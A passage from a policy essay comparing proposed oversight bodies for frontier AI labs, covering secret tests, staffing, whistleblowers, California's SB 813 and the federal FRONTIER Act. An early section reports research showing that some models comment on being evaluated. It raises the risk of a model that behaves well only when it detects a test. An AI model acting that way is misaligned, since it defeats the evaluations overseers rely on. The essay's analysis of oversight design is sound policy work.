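A lab that knew the questions in a safety test could cheat in a similar way, so Hassabis wants the standards body eventually to write its own secret tests. Thomas proposes that the SRO's technical staff design the tests but does not say whether the labs may see them. Researchers on loan from the labs would help draft the rules, so the SRO would need to keep the final questions from them.

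Test questions are difficult to keep secret. If testers send them to a model running on the lab's own computers, the lab can record them. The body could run the model on its own machines instead, but then it would have to protect a copy of the weights from theft. It could also use each set of questions only once, which would be expensive for a trial with human volunteers.

The model itself may detect that it is being tested. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions research by the safety group Neo Research, which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and other Chinese models increasingly generate comments that they are being evaluated. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, even questions its developer had never seen would not reveal how it behaves otherwise, so testers would also need to study it in ordinary use.

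### Separate staff for writing and enforcing rules

At the NASD, the same member firms helped write rules, approve prosecutions and judge cases. Thomas would have technical staff draft the rules and design the tests, and a separate enforcement staff run the tests and audit each lab's practices, from its choice of training data to its monitoring after release. An examiner who had not written a test would have less reason to defend it when it missed something.

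The two groups would still answer to the same board, which would approve the rules and hear appeals from labs. Industry governors could therefore decide appeals by a competitor, or by a company that had invested in theirs. Leaving appeals to the independent governors would be an easy improvement.

Thomas also wants most disputes to end in a settlement that fixes the problem, with formal hearings only for the rare cases that cannot be settled. That is sensible when a lab has made an honest mistake, but a private settlement can hide a serious finding. The industry body could publish its findings even when it imposed no penalty.

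The CFR proposal would go further and put the standards, the equipment and the evaluations in separate institutions. The evaluations might go to a research organisation with security expertise, such as RAND, working with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Labs would then have no single board to capture. The separation could also slow the work, because testers are often the first to notice that a standard no longer measures anything useful, and they would need a quick way to tell the people who write it.

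### Limits on moving between lab and body

Thomas expects full-time staff to become loyal to the SRO, but does not propose a waiting period before they can join a lab. Economists found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join. A safety tester could face a stronger temptation, since labs pay far more than patent law firms do.

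A two-year ban would weaken that temptation but make recruitment harder. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year, a tester could lose $2 million by observing it, so the body might have to keep paying former staff. California, where many of the labs are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so Congress would probably have to write the ban into the statute.

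The ban would not cover researchers on loan, because they remain employed by their lab. The body could instead bar them from any decision affecting their own lab's unreleased models, and ask the lab to fix their pay before the loan began.

The CFR proposal would make evaluation a career in its own right instead of "a waystation to frontier company employment". It includes scholarships for students who agree to serve as evaluators afterwards, like those the intelligence agencies offer. Producing experienced testers this way would take years, but they would depend less on the labs for their next job.

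### Safety officers and whistleblowers

Outsiders can miss a danger that people inside a lab already know about. Thomas proposes that each lab designate safety officers, who would form a committee that could communicate directly with the SRO's board. The electricity grid's SRO has a similar committee of industry experts. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on safety tests, and an officer who approved a false result could lose the right to do that work anywhere.

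A licence would give a safety officer a professional reason to resist an employer, as it does for an actuary. But the employer would still set the officer's salary, and the Boeing employees who represented the FAA show how weak such independence can be. The SRO could require a lab to get its approval before dismissing or demoting a safety officer.

Other employees need protection too. Thomas's April proposal recommended it, and according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the June draft of a federal AI bill would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers. California already protects some frontier lab employees who report catastrophic risks. An SRO could add a reporting channel that bypasses its members, so that researchers would not have to complain to a board that includes an executive from their own lab.

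The SEC protects whistleblowers and also pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. It has paid out more than $2 billion since the programme began. A similar reward might persuade lab employees to speak up even if they would lose valuable shares by doing so. But a report helps only if somebody investigates it, and the SEC received detailed warnings about Madoff for years without uncovering his fraud.

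### Published findings and dissents

If an SRO published its findings, outside experts could check whether it was passing models it should have failed. The CFR paper recommends deciding in advance who sees which information. Everyone could see a model's rating, the lab would get the detailed findings, and people with security clearances would see the dangerous details. Officials tend to classify more and more information if nobody sets limits at the start.

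A rating leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public transparency alone cannot show whether a lab is safe, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. An SRO could still publish the pass mark, the number of questions, the uncertainty in the result and a reason for each detail it withholds.

The industry body could also publish votes and dissents. Thomas would require the supervisor to explain its decisions about rules but would not require dissenting governors to publish their reasons. Outsiders could learn from a dissent that the independent members disagreed about a risk. The chair could discourage dissents by pressing for agreement before the formal vote, so the body should also publish the drafts that staff first proposed.

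The CFR proposal also calls for the body to describe its early results as provisional, and to certify a lab's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. Continuous monitoring suits systems that change after release. But certifying processes alone would repeat the experience of the chemical industry, where outside audits of management systems had no measurable effect on pollution, so the labs would still need limits on what their models could do.

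### A supervisor that can act alone

Supervision is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on people inside the SRO wanting to use it. The supervisor Thomas proposes could write a rule when the SRO failed to, punish a lab directly, and sanction the SRO for neglecting its duties. Experience with the electric grid supports this arrangement, since NERC moved much faster when its supervisor set a deadline.

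The supervisor, rather than the SRO, would set the membership threshold and write the rules for open-weight models, so closed labs could not vote to burden open competitors. It could also keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. An American company that deployed one of these models would have to attest that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

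Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but would have no votes or board seats. Thomas argues, probably rightly, that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American safety rules. A lab such as Moonshot would have to rely on the supervisor to treat it fairly.

The supervisor might still lack the engineers to notice a weak rule, or the White House might tell the supervisor to write one. The SRO's independent governors could refuse to propose a weaker rule, but they could not stop the supervisor from imposing one unless a court found the supervisor's reasons inadequate.

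### Giving the rules to a direct regulator

The simplest way to keep labs from voting on their own rules is to have a public agency write them. Amodei's proposed agency could block a release, and, according to Gadinis, the Republican senator John Thune wants an office with the same power. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a regulator that would set minimum safety standards for a handful of wealthy developers. States could pass stricter laws, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

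ARI's regulator would take industry practice into account when setting standards, and would need to because the labs invented most of the methods. But a standard based on weak practice will also be weak, as the offshore regulator found when it adopted the oil industry's own rules.

An agency may also be slow to define its terms. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

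Gadinis's main objection is that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. In May, for example, Trump cancelled the signing of an AI testing order an hour beforehand because it might slow innovation. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration, whose legitimacy depends on the fact that it cannot drop its approval rules just because they inconvenience drug companies. The order Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary system.

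The drug agency's rules are harder to suspend because Congress wrote many of them into law. A statute could similarly require an AI regulator to test every covered model and publish its reasons for each approval. A president could still choose a lenient head for the regulator, but the regulator would have to leave a record that courts, Congress and voters could examine.

### An independent standards board

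Gadinis would take rule-setting away from both the labs and the president and give it to a private board. Outside auditors would check whether each lab had met the board's standard. The labs already publish safety frameworks and run internal reviews, but in Gadinis's view they cannot provide independent confirmation that they followed their own procedures.

The model for these safeguards is accounting, where the profession set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. For about 25 years the committee was effectively a club, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a full-time board took over the work, and its members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require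 companies to use the board's standards.

The United States has its own private board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can recognise a private body's standards only if the body meets legal criteria, such as keeping its rules up to date. The SEC also continues to oversee the board.

This history supports a private board, but the outcome depended heavily on the SEC. The profession gave up control because the SEC had something the profession wanted. In late 2026, SAFA's founders faced no similar demand to give up control. The government could make one by announcing that federal agencies would buy only models that meet SAFA's standards, and that it would recognise those standards only once the labs had given up control of them.

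An industry can still influence a standards board that is independent of it. In 1993 the board that sets American accounting standards proposed that companies count employees' stock options as a cost. Technology companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate condemned it by 88 votes to 9, and the board backed down. It adopted the rule in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. An AI standards board that threatened to delay a popular model could expect at least as much pressure.

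Accountants also agreed on what they were measuring. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warns that the rapid spread of inconsistent AI audit standards could do active harm, and proposes a permanent board to keep revising them. This would help keep tests up to date, but the board would still have to decide how much danger was acceptable, and Gadinis's design gives voters little say in that choice.

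### Government-licensed verifiers

A government could instead license several private organisations to judge whether labs are safe. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this arrangement "regulatory markets". Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments should put more effort into building institutions that can produce good rules, as well as into the rules themselves.

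#### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. A week after the signing, Gadinis wrote that California had "registered the inspectors". That claim was premature because the state had not yet decided who would qualify.

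The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that labs do not have to use a verifier. It does give them an incentive to order audits, because a court may consider a completed audit as evidence when someone sues a developer over harm. But a lab that mainly wants protection in court may prefer an easy audit.

The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The labs will therefore help shape the criteria for their inspectors, although the agency decides.

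#### The FRONTIER Act

The federal version is more demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June and introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

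The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two kinds of check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Transformer considered this second check the best part of the June draft, since audits under a law passed by the Illinois legislature cover only whether a company follows its own framework.

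Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would approve them. The bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification, argues that competition and accountability will together keep methods up to date.

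The threat of losing a licence would be a good incentive if failures were discovered quickly. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years. The government would have to retest some approved models itself to know which verifiers deserved their licences.

The bill's definition of "safe enough" is also weak, because it requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion accident, because the expected harm would be only $5 billion. Developers and their customers would receive many of those benefits, while other people could bear most of the harm.

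A verifier could not stop a release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. The secretary, whose department promotes American AI exports, would then decide whether to suspend the model, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

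The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits or incident reports. It would leave general state laws in place, so people could still sue under them. That matters because private lawsuits helped expose the brokers' pricing convention.

### When a lab chooses and pays its auditor

The California law, SB 813, and the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, both let a lab choose and pay its own verifier. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act forbids a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. Under either rule, a verifier still has a reason to be lenient, because the lab decides whether to hire it again the next year.

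Verifiers of the largest labs would have very few clients. If six labs were split equally among three verifiers, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, was a much larger firm with many clients, yet it approved misleading accounts for Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000. An independent board had written the accounting standards, so Gadinis's separation of standards from industry would not have been enough to prevent this.

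An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how the conflict of interest might be reduced. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For one group of factories, economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

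The result fits Anthropic's suggestion of assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund. Rechecks would be harder for AI, because a model's ability to help with a weapon is harder to measure than smoke. Random assignment would also work poorly if only one or two organisations knew how to do a particular test.

Labs can influence an audit through access as well as payment. In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer makes that judgement, so an assessor might arrive too late to find a problem or see too little to recognise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best current assessments lack features common in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on confidential information. It proposes four levels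 of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that can withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a developer's unredacted records at any time, which is a large improvement on current practice. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent. But the June draft would have shielded verifiers from liability, IAPP reports, and that would have removed one reason for them to be careful.

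### The designs compared

The table compares the safeguards in four designs. SAFA's founders had not published a charter, so its safeguards could turn out stronger than the table shows. "Direct regulator" means a federal agency that writes the rules and can block a release, as in Amodei's proposal.

| Safeguard | Hassabis's body | SAFA as reported | Thomas's SRO | Direct regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
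| Independent board majority | Not in his essay, though he told Axios he wanted one; method of selection unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, but industry governors can block candidates | No industry seats, but the president controls the leaders |
| Levy instead of members' fees | Unspecified; most money from industry | Unspecified | Yes, on computing suppliers | Depends on the law |
| Tests the labs have not seen | Yes, eventually | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
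| Separate rule-writing and enforcement staff | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, but under one board | Unspecified |
| Limits on moving between lab and body | Unspecified | Unspecified | Weak; permanent staff, but labs lend researchers | Partial, under federal ethics law |
| Published findings and dissents | Unspecified | Unspecified | Partial; the supervisor explains its decisions on rules | Partial, under public records law |
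| Protected whistleblowers | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, with safety officers who can reach the board | Depends on the law |
| Supervisor that can write and enforce rules | Federal oversight; powers unspecified | No | Yes | The agency does both itself, subject to Congress and the courts |
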